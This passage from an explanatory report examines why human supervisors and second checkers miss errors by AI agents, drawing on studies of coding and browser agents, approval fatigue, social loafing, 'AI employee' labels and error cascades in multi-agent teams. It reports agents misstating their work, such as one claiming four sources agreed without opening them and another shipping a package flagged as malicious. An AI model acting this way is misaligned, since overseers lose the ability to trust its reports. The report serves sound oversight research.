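Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had fixed a silent defect. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79 per cent) where they had failed to fix one. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but mainly for comparing tasks done by the same person. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. This doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors, because diagnosing and repairing a defect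 takes time.

Programming skill seemed to help people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did.

After a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when one correct task came in between. If this is right, a supervisor's alertness after an agent's mistake may fade after a single success. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and two more fixes would have tripled the rate. The two groups also faced partly different tasks, which varied greatly in difficulty, though the difference in fix rates remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Across the whole experiment,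 participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39 per cent) as after one (40 per cent). Dissanayake and colleagues describe the fading effect as suggestive, and it needs testing in a larger experiment.

Two of the three programs in each round were defective, so errors were common and no participant saw a long run of correct work. Participants still left 43 of 71 silent defects in place. Rarity and long-term complacency can't explain those misses, and in a real job both would add to them. But the tasks had no real consequences, and some participants said they would check important work more carefully. The researchers had also planted the silent defects themselves, so the percentages can't be used as detection rates for other agents.

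### A clearer view of the agent's steps

If supervisors do not know where to look, a better display might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of an agent that uses a web browser to find information and complete tasks. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and reviewed the agent's work in its existing display, which listed every step with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had not found the price for a child and had estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the long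 list of steps tiring to review, and one said it was hard to go back to a point they had missed, a difficulty much like that of a supervisor who is out of the loop. Three others had doubts about how the agent was working but decided not to check.

The second study compared three shorter summaries of finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52 per cent with a text linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But a sensible plan can hide a mistake in one of its steps. For example, an agent can read, match and pay in the correct order and still send money to a fraudster.

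For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
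| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy was two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that the gain came from rejecting two fewer correct answers, and that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. With the display that produced the gain, participants found errors faster when they found them, and were surer that nothing was wrong when they missed them.

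The study had 12 participants, so these estimates are rough. The data are compatible with anything from a moderate loss of accuracy to a large gain, and the increase in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers could be almost zero or very large. The study is still a reason not to judge a display by how quickly and confidently people work with it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared the marks by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a green mark. A finance display built this way would show a green mark beside "bank details confirmed" even if the invoice agent had confirmed them against the forged invoice.

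### Approving 93 per cent

Many agents ask for permission before they act. Claude Code, a coding agent, does so by default before it runs commands or changes files. Users accept 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

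Approval fatigue may combine several of the causes above. Requests keep coming, the agent has usually been right, and dangerous requests are rare. The 93 per cent figure doesn't measure this fatigue, because it doesn't show how many of the requests people should have refused.

An acceptance rate of 93 per cent can't prove that review failed unless we also know how many requests deserved refusal, which Anthropic doesn't report. If 70 of 1,000 requests deserve refusal, a perfectly careful user refuses those 70 and accepts 93 per cent. A user who refuses 70 at random also accepts 93 per cent, but stops only about five of the bad ones. If only ten deserved refusal, the careful user would accept 99 per cent, and a user who accepted 93 per cent would be refusing at least 60 harmless requests. The rate proves that review failed only in a case such as 200 requests deserving refusal, where a user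 who accepted 93 per cent must have let at least 130 bad ones through.

If the finance manager approves 198 of 200 payments, an auditor can't tell from this whether the manager checked every payment or rejected two at random. To find out, the auditor would have to identify wrong payments by checking a sample independently, or plant some false ones, and then count how many the manager stopped. Repeating the count after a month of trouble-free batches would show whether the manager had become less attentive, which the auditor might not see from the approval rate.

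## Second checks, job titles and the spreading of responsibility

A company that doubts whether one supervisor will catch an agent's errors can ask a second person to check the same work. If a clerk and a manager each independently missed one false payment in five, only one in 25 would get past both. But people who know that somebody else is checking may look less carefully, in which case the second check adds less than this calculation suggests.

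### Social loafing

Social loafing is when people put less effort into a shared task than they would into the same task done alone. A group can also underperform because its members get in each other's way, so psychologists had to separate poor coordination from weaker motivation. In 1974 Ingham and colleagues did this by having people pull a rope with partners who only pretended to pull. People pulled less hard when they thought others were helping, even though there was nobody to coordinate with.

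Steven Karau and Kipling Williams pooled the research on social loafing in 1993. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) summarises the conditions that make loafing worse, all of which can arise in the finance team.

| People loaf more when ... | In the finance team |
|---|---|
| nobody can identify or evaluate each member's contribution | The log shows that the clerk and the manager both passed the batch, but not who looked at which payment |
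| the task seems to have little value | The manager sees the daily batch as paperwork |
| a partner performs well | The clerk hasn't let a wrong payment through for months |
| their own input duplicates a partner's | Both compare the same amounts with the same orders |

An ordinary double check meets most of these conditions by design. It repeats work that a colleague has usually done well, and if the batch is correct, nobody can tell whether the second person contributed anything.

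Working with others can also improve performance. People often do simple, well-practised tasks better when someone else is present, and they may compete if others can see who did what. Riether and colleagues (2012) found that a robot's presence affected people's performance in this way too. So people don't inevitably make less effort beside a machine.

### One check after another

Cymek and Manzey (2022) had two people check the quality of chemical products, one after the other. The second person could see that the first made almost no errors. Over time, the second checkers checked less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

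Second checkers may make less effort without being lazy. If the first person finds 95 of 100 errors, the second can find at most five, which may not seem worth the work. Workers in the model by Huang and colleagues stop checking for much the same reason. The company may value finding those five errors far more than the second checker does.

A manager who sees the clerk's tick beside every payment before checking the batch is not checking separately, even if both of them sign. The EU's AI Act requires separate checks by at least two people for some biometric identifications.

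### Checking after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch then tested what happens when a robot makes the first check. In their study, 42 students looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards that contained 96 defects in total. The pictures were blurred, and students moved a small window over each one to see part of it sharply, which let the researchers record how much of each board a student uncovered and how long they spent on it.

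One group worked alone. The other received each board after a robot arm called Panda had appeared to inspect it, with red marks around the defects. The robot only made the movements of an inspection, and the researchers supplied the marks. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures, but five of the 24 defects in the last 80 were unmarked. The participants had to find any defects the robot had missed and remove any wrong marks.

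People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while people checking after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each board and sped up from about 19 seconds a picture to about 11. They also gave similar ratings of their effort, performance and how responsible they felt.

The researchers had expected people in the robot group to search less of each board and spend less time on it, but found neither. They suggest that these participants kept moving the window but paid less attention to what it showed. In a 2007 study by Sarter and colleagues, most pilots likewise looked at the display that showed the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

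In their experiment with a coding agent, Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between perceived oversight (roughly, how well people think they are checking), behavioural oversight (what they do to check) and effective oversight (whether their checking exposes the error). In the circuit-board study, the two groups differed only in effective oversight. A company that recorded how long the manager kept each payment on screen, or asked whether the manager felt responsible for it, could likewise miss a failure of effective oversight.

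The statistical evidence is fairly weak. The published *p*-value of .029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about .07, just above the usual limit of .05. The comparison is also based on only five defects.

Complacency, as well as social loafing, may have played a part, because the robot had been right for three-quarters of the session. The rarity of unmarked defects may also have mattered. People working alone had 24 defects to find in every 80 pictures, while those in the robot group had no unmarked defects to find until the last 80. A third group that saw the same marks but believed they came from a setting on its own software, not from a teammate, could have helped to separate these causes. The cause matters because recording who finds each defect might reduce loafing but wouldn't make unmarked defects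 less rare.

An earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) found no measurable loss of performance when people worked in a team. Participants filled gift bags with cotton balls of given colours, once alone and once with either a human or a robot partner. The number of bags and the number of mistakes did not differ between the two conditions, although people with a robot tended to report the least effort. The researchers thought their measures might have been too coarse or the team setting too weak. Slacking off may also be easier to notice when people fill bags than when they look for cracks, because an empty bag is easier to see than a missed crack.

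### What the second check is worth

In the circuit-board experiment as a whole, people working alone found about 80 per cent of defects and missed about 20 per cent.

| Who inspects the boards | Defects that get through, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| A person alone | About 19 |
| The robot alone | 5 |
| The robot, then a person as attentive as those working alone | 0.8 |
| The robot, then a person, as measured | 1.7 |

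The second check was still worth having, since it cut missed defects by two-thirds. But about twice as many got through as tests of people working alone would predict. A company that based its safety calculations on such tests would underestimate how many defects get through.

In this experiment only the second checker could relax, because the researchers had fixed the robot's marks in advance. When both checkers are people, the clerk may rely on the manager's later approval while the manager relies on the clerk's earlier check. If each catches a share *d* of the errors independently, the share that gets past both is

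(1 − *d*)²

One careful person who catches 80 per cent of errors lets 20 per cent through. Two people do better only if each catches more than about 55 per cent. If each catches 60 per cent, 16 per cent of errors still get through, which is a small gain for twice the work. The result is worse if both tend to overlook the same kind of error, such as a new account number.

Karau and Williams's findings suggest that the manager could finish checking before seeing the clerk's results, and that the log could record who found each error. The two could also divide the work, with the clerk phoning suppliers about new accounts and the manager comparing amounts. Each person's contribution would then be unique, but nobody would check either part a second time.

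### A tool, an AI employee or a human employee

Responsibility can also shift from the supervisor to the agent. Some companies give their agents names and job titles and put them on the organisation chart. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in finance and human resources. Twenty-three per cent said their company listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart, and 31 per cent said their company's leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate.

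One of their illustrations is an invented accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job description and monthly performance reviews and would fit into the finance team. It matches invoices to orders and can schedule routine invoices for the next payment run, but a manager has to sign off before any money is paid out.

In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares this with naming a spreadsheet. She says people usually blame themselves for a mistake in a spreadsheet, but if they called it Steve, they might eventually conclude that Steve was at fault. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that a manager described something similar to the researchers. People in that manager's organisation ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when they find an error by its agent.

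Wiles and colleagues tested the effect of such labels by inviting the surveyed managers to review five documents in 20 minutes. Finance managers received budget reports and the others received job descriptions, all with planted errors. The researchers told a third of the managers that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another third were told that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee, and the rest that they came from Alex, a human employee. Both employees were described as reporting to the manager. The label did not affect which documents a manager received.

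Across the 813 managers in the analysis, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool had no significant effect on the errors they caught, their requests for further review or the responsibility they took for the documents. The effects appeared only among managers whose companies already listed agents on a chart. The table shows estimates for this subgroup from the March 2026 version of the paper.

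| Managers whose companies list AI agents | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Asked for another review when asking could cost them | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% | 0% |

The last column is only a rough guide. HRD and Krass both report that managers were most careful with the human employee's work, but the March paper doesn't present the gap between the human employee and the tool as established.

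The best-known result is that the "AI employee" label cut error detection by 16 per cent, a figure that HRD also gives for the July version of the paper. In March it referred to the F1 score, which combines the share of real errors that a manager flagged (*R*) with the share of flags that were correct (*P*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The score fell from 0.44 to 0.37. The share of errors caught fell from 37 to 30 per cent, and the share of flags that were correct fell from about 70 to 62 per cent. This looks more like less careful reading than the higher threshold for flagging that people adopt when errors are rare. A higher threshold should have made a larger share of their flags correct.

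### Passing the work on

Nearly everyone wanted further review when requesting it carried no penalty, including 98 per cent of managers in the comparison group. The researchers then changed the rules so that a manager who requested another review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more. Under these rules, the "AI employee" label raised the share of the subgroup requesting review from 50 to 72 per cent, a relative increase of 44 per cent.

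In a blog post also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Heil writes that a later version of the paper calls this a "hot potato" effect. Wiles told HRD that managers don't necessarily think the AI's work is good, but feel that checking it is "already not my job".

On a more charitable reading, asking for help was often the right choice, because the average manager caught well under half of the errors. Wiles and colleagues also measured how often managers' requests matched their need for help. In the subgroup, the "AI employee" label raised the match from about half of cases to about two-thirds. Some managers may have known that they had read carelessly, but the match could also have improved simply because more managers did badly and more asked for help.

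Whether the company ends up worse off depends on the next reviewer, and Heil notes that the researchers didn't observe the later review or the final quality. Suppose managers' requests for a second review were unrelated to how many errors they had caught. The next reviewer would then have to find about 37 per cent of the remaining errors for the "AI employee" group to match the "AI tool" group, which is the same share that managers in the tool group caught on their first reading. The company would be paying for 44 per cent more second reviews to get the same quality, and quality would be worse if the second reviewers made less effort, as they did in Cymek and Manzey's study.

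### How much weight the subgroup can bear

A finding in a subgroup is weaker evidence than the same finding in the whole sample, because researchers who compare enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance. Registering the comparison in advance guards against this. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and requests for further review among the outcomes but doesn't mention managers whose companies put agents on org charts. The full analysis plan is not public. According to Heil, this subgroup was not the main one the researchers registered.

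The subgroup was also small. If it included 23 per cent of the 813 managers, each label had only about 60. If the label had the same effect on error detection whether or not a company listed agents, a difference as large as the one in the March paper would still turn up about three times in a hundred. Wiles and colleagues also divided the managers by daily AI use, industry and company size to check their explanation. A strict correction for all four divisions would raise that figure to about 12 in a hundred. The result on requests for review is stronger and would survive this correction, while the shifts in responsibility are weaker than both the review and error-detection results.

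Some features of the study count in its favour. Managers answered the question about charts before the experiment, so the label can't have influenced their answers. Dividing the managers in the other three ways didn't produce the same pattern. The researchers also had a reason to expect the effect among people used to treating an agent as a colleague, since the label "AI employee" may mean little to anyone else.

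But companies that list agents on their organization charts are larger on average than those that don't, and more of their surveyed managers held middle-level posts. The experiment can therefore show how the label affected these managers, but not that listing agents on the chart made them susceptible to it.

The labels also differed in more than the job title. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and had done the drafting. Managers may have been responding to either difference. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers did not seem to be less careful with him.

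Three of the four researchers came from the BCG Henderson Institute, the think tank of Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on AI. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) says that managers found 18 per cent fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee, but doesn't mention that this applies only to a subgroup. A summary of the article that Kropp, Bedard and colleagues wrote for managers also leaves out this limit. The paper itself plainly reports that there was no average effect, so the problem is mainly BCG's presentation of the result. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that they were not telling companies to keep AI off their organisation charts.

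The finance manager could reasonably drop the job title if it brings no benefit, without expecting much from the change. One common reason for using such titles is to make staff more willing to adopt AI, but the experiment found no clear effect on that willingness.

### Rank and speaking up

A job title can also imply a rank, and in human crews rank affects who points out an error. In December 1978 a United Airlines jet circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The first officer and the flight engineer mentioned the falling fuel level, but the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. US investigators blamed the captain for not responding to the warnings and also faulted the other two for not making the urgency clear to him. Airlines later trained captains to invite challenges and junior crew to make them.

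Safety researchers use the term "authority gradient" for a difference in status or experience within a team, and a steep one can discourage people from speaking up. In terms of the five steps of supervision, the Portland crew noticed the sign of trouble, but their warning did not lead to a decision. A second check may therefore be less useful than the company expects when one checker outranks the other. If a manager has already approved a payment, the clerk checking it may prefer to assume that the manager knows something the clerk doesn't.

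*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that something similar may happen when people delegate to AI, but it doesn't test this experimentally. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, ALEX-3 reported to the manager, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to an agent that ranks above them.

The "AI employee" label didn't significantly change managers' confidence in signing off the documents, in the subgroup or overall. It also had no clear effect on how much authority they wanted to give the AI. Managers told that a human had drafted the documents, however, were 23 percentage points more likely to recommend giving the drafter at least some power to decide. So managers in the subgroup seem to have assigned more of the blame to the AI employee without trusting it more. A company that surveyed only managers' trust in the agent would not see that they had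 begun to check it less.

Fortune also reports 7 per cent more concern about being replaced and 10 per cent less trust in how companies would use AI. The March paper's survey found a similar pattern among managers whose leaders talked about AI as an employee or teammate. But this was a correlation, and in the experiment the labels didn't significantly change managers' worries about their jobs.

An agent's rank might still silence people who are reluctant to challenge whoever gave it that rank. If the finance director introduces the payment agent as "senior payments controller", a clerk who doubts one of its payments would also be doubting the director's choice. Wiles told HRD that managers tend to assume their organisation wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee. A clerk has even less standing than a manager to question that choice, though no experiment here tested whether a senior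 title makes junior staff query fewer errors.

### A person who answers for the agent

Some advise against treating agents like employees, but *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends doing more of it, with defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. Wiles and colleagues recommend that each agent have a named human owner responsible for its work, and that companies set minimum standards for reviewing important decisions. They also recommend that requests for further review supplement careful checking rather than replace it.

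The two pieces of advice conflict less than their headlines suggest, because Fuller also wants people to remain responsible for oversight and risk. The payment agent could have a written description of its duties and a monthly count of its errors, while the chart shows the manager's name and doesn't present the agent as a colleague. If a false payment went out, people would ask why the manager's checks missed it as well as why the agent made it.

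Karau and Williams found that people loaf less when others can identify and evaluate their work, which gives some reason to expect that naming an owner would help. But naming an owner who lacks the time or information to check only settles in advance whom the company will blame. Wiles and colleagues didn't include a named owner in their experiment, so it doesn't show how much of the lost checking a named owner would restore.

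## How errors pass from one team member to the next

When a checker misses an error, whoever uses the work next may take the error as fact. An error that other members accept and build on is called an error cascade, and it can lead the whole team to believe one person's or agent's mistake.

### Individual and shared errors

In 1999 Kunihide Sasou and James Reason, who studied accidents in nuclear plants, aircraft and ships, published a classification of team errors. They called an error individual if one member made it and shared if several or all members did. They also called an error independent if the information available to whoever made it was essentially correct, and dependent if some of that information was wrong or missing.

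*Collective Failure* (Bell and Kozlowski, 2011) describes how individual errors spread. In 1988, radar operators on the warship USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and reported that it was descending when it was climbing. The rest of the command team acted on these reports, and the ship shot the airliner down, killing 290 people. Team members can also share an error, which makes them little help in catching it. The 2018 collision of the frigate Helge Ingstad with a tanker may be an example. Josten suggests that the bridge team had settled on a wrong picture of the situation and then looked for information that confirmed it.

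Sasou and Reason found three ways a team can fail to recover from an error. The first two human cases in the table come from Bell and Kozlowski, and the third is the Portland crash.

| The team doesn't ... | Among people | In the finance team |
|---|---|---|
| detect the error | One team supplied data for the Mars Climate Orbiter in pounds of force, and another read them as newtons | The manager sees that a bank account matches the supplier record, but the record is wrong |
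| point it out | A medical student saw a colleague insert a catheter without sterile preparation, assumed this was normal with children, and said nothing | The clerk doubts the account but assumes that the manager has checked it |
| correct it | The crew mentioned the falling fuel level, and the captain did not act in time | The clerk attaches a note, but nobody reads it before the batch goes out |

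If *d* is the chance that somebody detects an error, *i* the chance that this person then points it out, and *c* the chance that the team then corrects it, the chance of recovery is

*d* × *i* × *c*

If a team detects 80 per cent of errors, points out 70 per cent of those it detects and corrects 90 per cent of those pointed out, about half of all errors persist, even though each rate looks sound. The five steps of supervision multiply in the same way, but they describe one supervisor. In a team, the person who notices an error may not be the one who can act on it, so recovery also depends on somebody speaking up. Detecting every error would raise recovery only to 63 per cent, while pointing out every detected error would raise it to 72 per cent.

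Speaking up can be much less likely than that. Bell and Kozlowski cite an analysis of 300 civil aviation incident reports, in which first officers tried to correct the error in only 30 per cent of the incidents where the captain was flying. Even if those captains had accepted every correction, their first officers could have corrected the error in at most 30 per cent of those incidents. Incident reports probably leave out many errors that crews caught quickly, so first officers may speak up more often in ordinary flying.

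### One wrong supplier record

Suppose the finance team has two suppliers with similar names, Hartley Cleaning and Hartley Catering. The catering company writes that it has changed banks, and the invoice agent saves the new account under the cleaning company. The letter was correct, so this is an independent error by one member.

The cleaning company's next invoice is genuine. The invoice agent drafts the payment using the account in the supplier record. The matching agent checks the amount and order number, which are correct, and passes the draft. The manager confirms that the account matches the supplier record and approves the batch. These are dependent errors because everyone after the invoice agent's slip worked from a false record.

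A week later the cleaning company phones to ask for its money. The clerk asks the invoice agent, which looks up the record and answers that the payment went to the account on file. The clerk tells the company it has been paid. The clerk and the manager now share the error, and several checks seem to support it, although they all rely on the same line in one record.

The phone call was the team's best chance of detecting the error, because the cleaning company knows its own account number. If the clerk had read out the number on file, the company would have said it was wrong. But recovery can also go wrong. In 1994 the first officer of a China Airlines jet accidentally set the engines to climb, and the crew's attempts to correct this led to a stall and a crash that killed 264 people. Similarly, the clerk might apologise to the company and send an urgent second payment to the same wrong account.

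Fixing the result of an error may leave its source in place. If the manager recovers the money but doesn't correct the record, next month's payment will also go to the wrong place. Somebody has to correct the record and then look for every other payment that relied on it.

Bell and Kozlowski expect individual errors to go uncaught more often when specialists work separately and combine their results at the end, because the specialists can't easily monitor one another. The finance team assembles its daily batch in much the same way.

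### Talking about what everyone already knows

People may not find such errors by talking to each other. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed why in 1985, in the experiment that began the research on hidden profiles. Groups of four students chose among three invented candidates for student president, one of whom was clearly the best when all the facts were considered. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read only some of them and missed many of the best candidate's strengths, though the group as a whole still had all the facts.

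More than four-fifths of the fully informed groups chose the best candidate, compared with fewer than a quarter of the groups with divided information. Discussion mostly confirmed members' existing preferences. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 such studies and found that groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best answer.

Simple probability explains part of this result. If each member who knows a fact has a chance *p* of mentioning it, and *n* members know it, the chance that it comes up is

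1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each member of a team of four has a 30 per cent chance (*p* = 0.3) of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that only one member knows comes up 30 per cent of the time, and a fact that all four know comes up 76 per cent of the time. Shared facts can therefore dominate the discussion even when nobody hides anything. When the clerk and the manager discuss the Hartley payment, both know that the account matched the record, but perhaps only the clerk remembers that the letter about a new bank came from the caterers.

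Language-model agents have a similar weakness, although the cause may be different. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot test of how well agents keep track of what other agents know, notes that agents often fail to combine information spread among them, even after successfully exchanging messages.

### Following those who went before

People can also converge on an error without discussion, because each sees what the others decided but not why. Economists call this an information cascade. Theorists described it in 1992, and Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested it in the laboratory in 1997.

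The experimenters used two urns. Urn A held two light balls and one dark ball, and urn B held one light and two dark. They chose an urn at random without revealing which. Six people then took turns privately drawing a ball from it, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it was. Each earned money for a correct guess. Later people heard the earlier guesses but did not see the earlier draws.

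If the first two people both say A, a third who draws a dark ball should still say A, because two light draws and one dark draw make A twice as likely as B. The third person would have said A whatever the draw, so the fourth learns nothing from that guess and should also say A. Everyone after that says A for the same reason, and the group never learns what they drew. Anderson and Holt found that people followed this pattern in most of the rounds where early guesses had created such an imbalance.

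The cascade is wrong whenever the first two people draw misleading balls, which happens one time in nine. If the line is long and people go by their own draw when the evidence is evenly balanced, the group ends up in a wrong cascade one time in five. If 25 people instead each guessed from their own draw and took a vote, the majority would be wrong only about 4 per cent of the time. Everyone in a cascade is behaving sensibly, so telling people to be more careful won't prevent the error.

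People rely on their own evidence more than the theory assumes. In 2010 Georg Weizsäcker reanalysed 13 of these experiments and found that participants went against their own draw less often than they should have. This costs them money individually, but it means their choices still reveal some of their private evidence to others.

The finance team should pass on the evidence as well as the verdict. A tick from the clerk shows the manager only that the clerk was satisfied. If the clerk writes "rang the number in the 2024 contract" instead, the manager can judge how far to rely on the check. A note of "account matches the record" would show that the check was very weak.

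*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures among AI agents that had to estimate probabilities. In one team, agents with a correct minority view abandoned it after the others criticized it. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones reached a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recommends preserving disagreement, checking evidence and having people review high-risk work.

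### What goes wrong between agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known classification of failures among agents. Six experts read about 150 records of agent teams at work, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and sorted the failures into 14 types. A language model then applied these types to 1,642 records from seven systems. Its labels mostly matched those of human experts.

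The published percentages add up to about 100, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found. Poor system design, such as unclear roles or steps that agents repeated needlessly, accounted for 44 per cent, misalignment between agents for 32 per cent and weak verification for 24 per cent. The table lists the failure types closest to Sasou and Reason's three.

| Recovery step | Type of failure among agents | Share of failures |
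|---|---|---|
| Detect | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Detect | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| Point out | Withholding important information | 0.85% |
| Correct | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |

Weak detection keeps the later figures low, because an agent can't withhold an error it hasn't detected. The low figures are therefore not evidence that agents nearly always speak up. Cemri and colleagues also warn that different causes can look the same in a record.

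Many of the checking agents did only superficial checks even when instructed to do more. In one case a chess program passed review because it compiled, although nobody had tested whether it followed the rules of chess. When the researchers added a check of whether the program met its overall purpose, one system's success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points.

These systems ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the percentages may no longer hold, but the types of failure have changed less. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had files that the others couldn't see. The researchers found no agent that went back to a source on its own initiative to check another agent's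 factual claim. One agent reported that four outlets agreed, with no contradictions, though it hadn't opened any of them.

Agents also failed after an error had come to light. One shopping agent noticed that a merchant's claim to be out of stock contradicted the warehouse list, but gave up the purchase anyway. In another run, a security agent marked a software package "BLOCK" because it was malicious, but it had no power to stop the release, and the agent in charge shipped the package. Where checks did happen, the system's rules enforced them, for example by automatically comparing two results and stopping if they differed.

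Shekkizhar and colleagues report which failures occur but not how often, and automatic tagging may have missed some. Agents that serve rival companies also have reasons to mislead each other that the finance team's agents lack. But spontaneous checking was absent in every scenario, including the cooperative ones. The finance manager should therefore not assume that the payment agent will question an account number it gets from the invoice agent.

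*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent can correct an earlier error instead of passing it on, or override an answer that was right. A company that tells its agents to be more suspicious of each other may get more corrections and more wrong overrides, so it has to count both.

It is hard to count how often errors spread between agents. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a study in which researchers planted errors, such as the wrong airport, among three travel-planning agents. The study's automatic judge had counted an agent's report of a teammate's error as the agent's own error, so an agent that warned about the wrong airport appeared to have adopted the mistake.

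### Whether the layout of the team matters

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how errors grow in different team layouts in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and layout with equal computing budgets. In an independent team, the agents work alone and the system joins up their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead agent directs and checks the others. In a decentralised team, all the agents debate. A hybrid team has a lead agent and some direct contact between the other agents.

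The paper reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, based on the length of the agents' records, and not the increase in wrong answers. The table lists them beside the average success rates, which can be used to calculate the relative number of failed tasks.

| Layout | Tasks completed | Failed tasks, relative to one agent | Amplification of extra work |
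|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim, Gu and colleagues' own estimate of the ratio of failed tasks is roughly 1.1 to 1.3. By either estimate, independent teams fail more often, but far less than 17 times as often. Amplification no longer predicted success on its own once the researchers accounted for other features of coordination.

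The kind of task mattered more. Centralised teams did better than single agents on financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate questions (63 per cent against 35 per cent), but worse on a planning task where each step depended on the one before (28 per cent against 57 per cent).

Newer work also complicates the idea that a central agent contains errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of an error like the spread of an infection. In its simplest form, an error grows in the early stages if

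*β* × *ρ* > *δ*

where *β* is how readily agents accept an error from a neighbour, *δ* is how often they get rid of it in each round, and *ρ* measures how densely they are connected. If three agents all exchange work with each other, *ρ* is 2. With *β* at 0.2 and *δ* at 0.3, the error grows by about 10 per cent a round (0.4 exceeds 0.3). If a better check raises *δ* to 0.5, it shrinks by about 10 per cent a round instead. Small improvements in correction can therefore make a large difference near the tipping point.

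In that paper's experiments, errors spread quickly through teams with a central hub and more slowly through decentralised ones, which seems to contradict Kim, Gu and colleagues. But the two papers used different measures: one measured the share of the system that an error reached, and the other measured extra work. A hub's effect also depends on whether the central agent checks what it receives. If it does, it can stop an error before the others see it, but if it only passes work along, or makes the error itself, the error reaches everybody at once. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) supports this reading, since its model predicts that the spread depends on where the error enters and whose output the system finally uses, as well as on the layout. In the finance team, the supplier record is a hub that passes information along without checking it, even though it is only a database.

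### Two checkers that make the same mistakes

A company might ask a second AI model to check the first. As with the clerk and the manager, the second check is worth less if both tend to miss the same errors. The share that gets past both is

*q*² + *r* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

where *q* is the share that each misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In the table, each checker misses 20 per cent.

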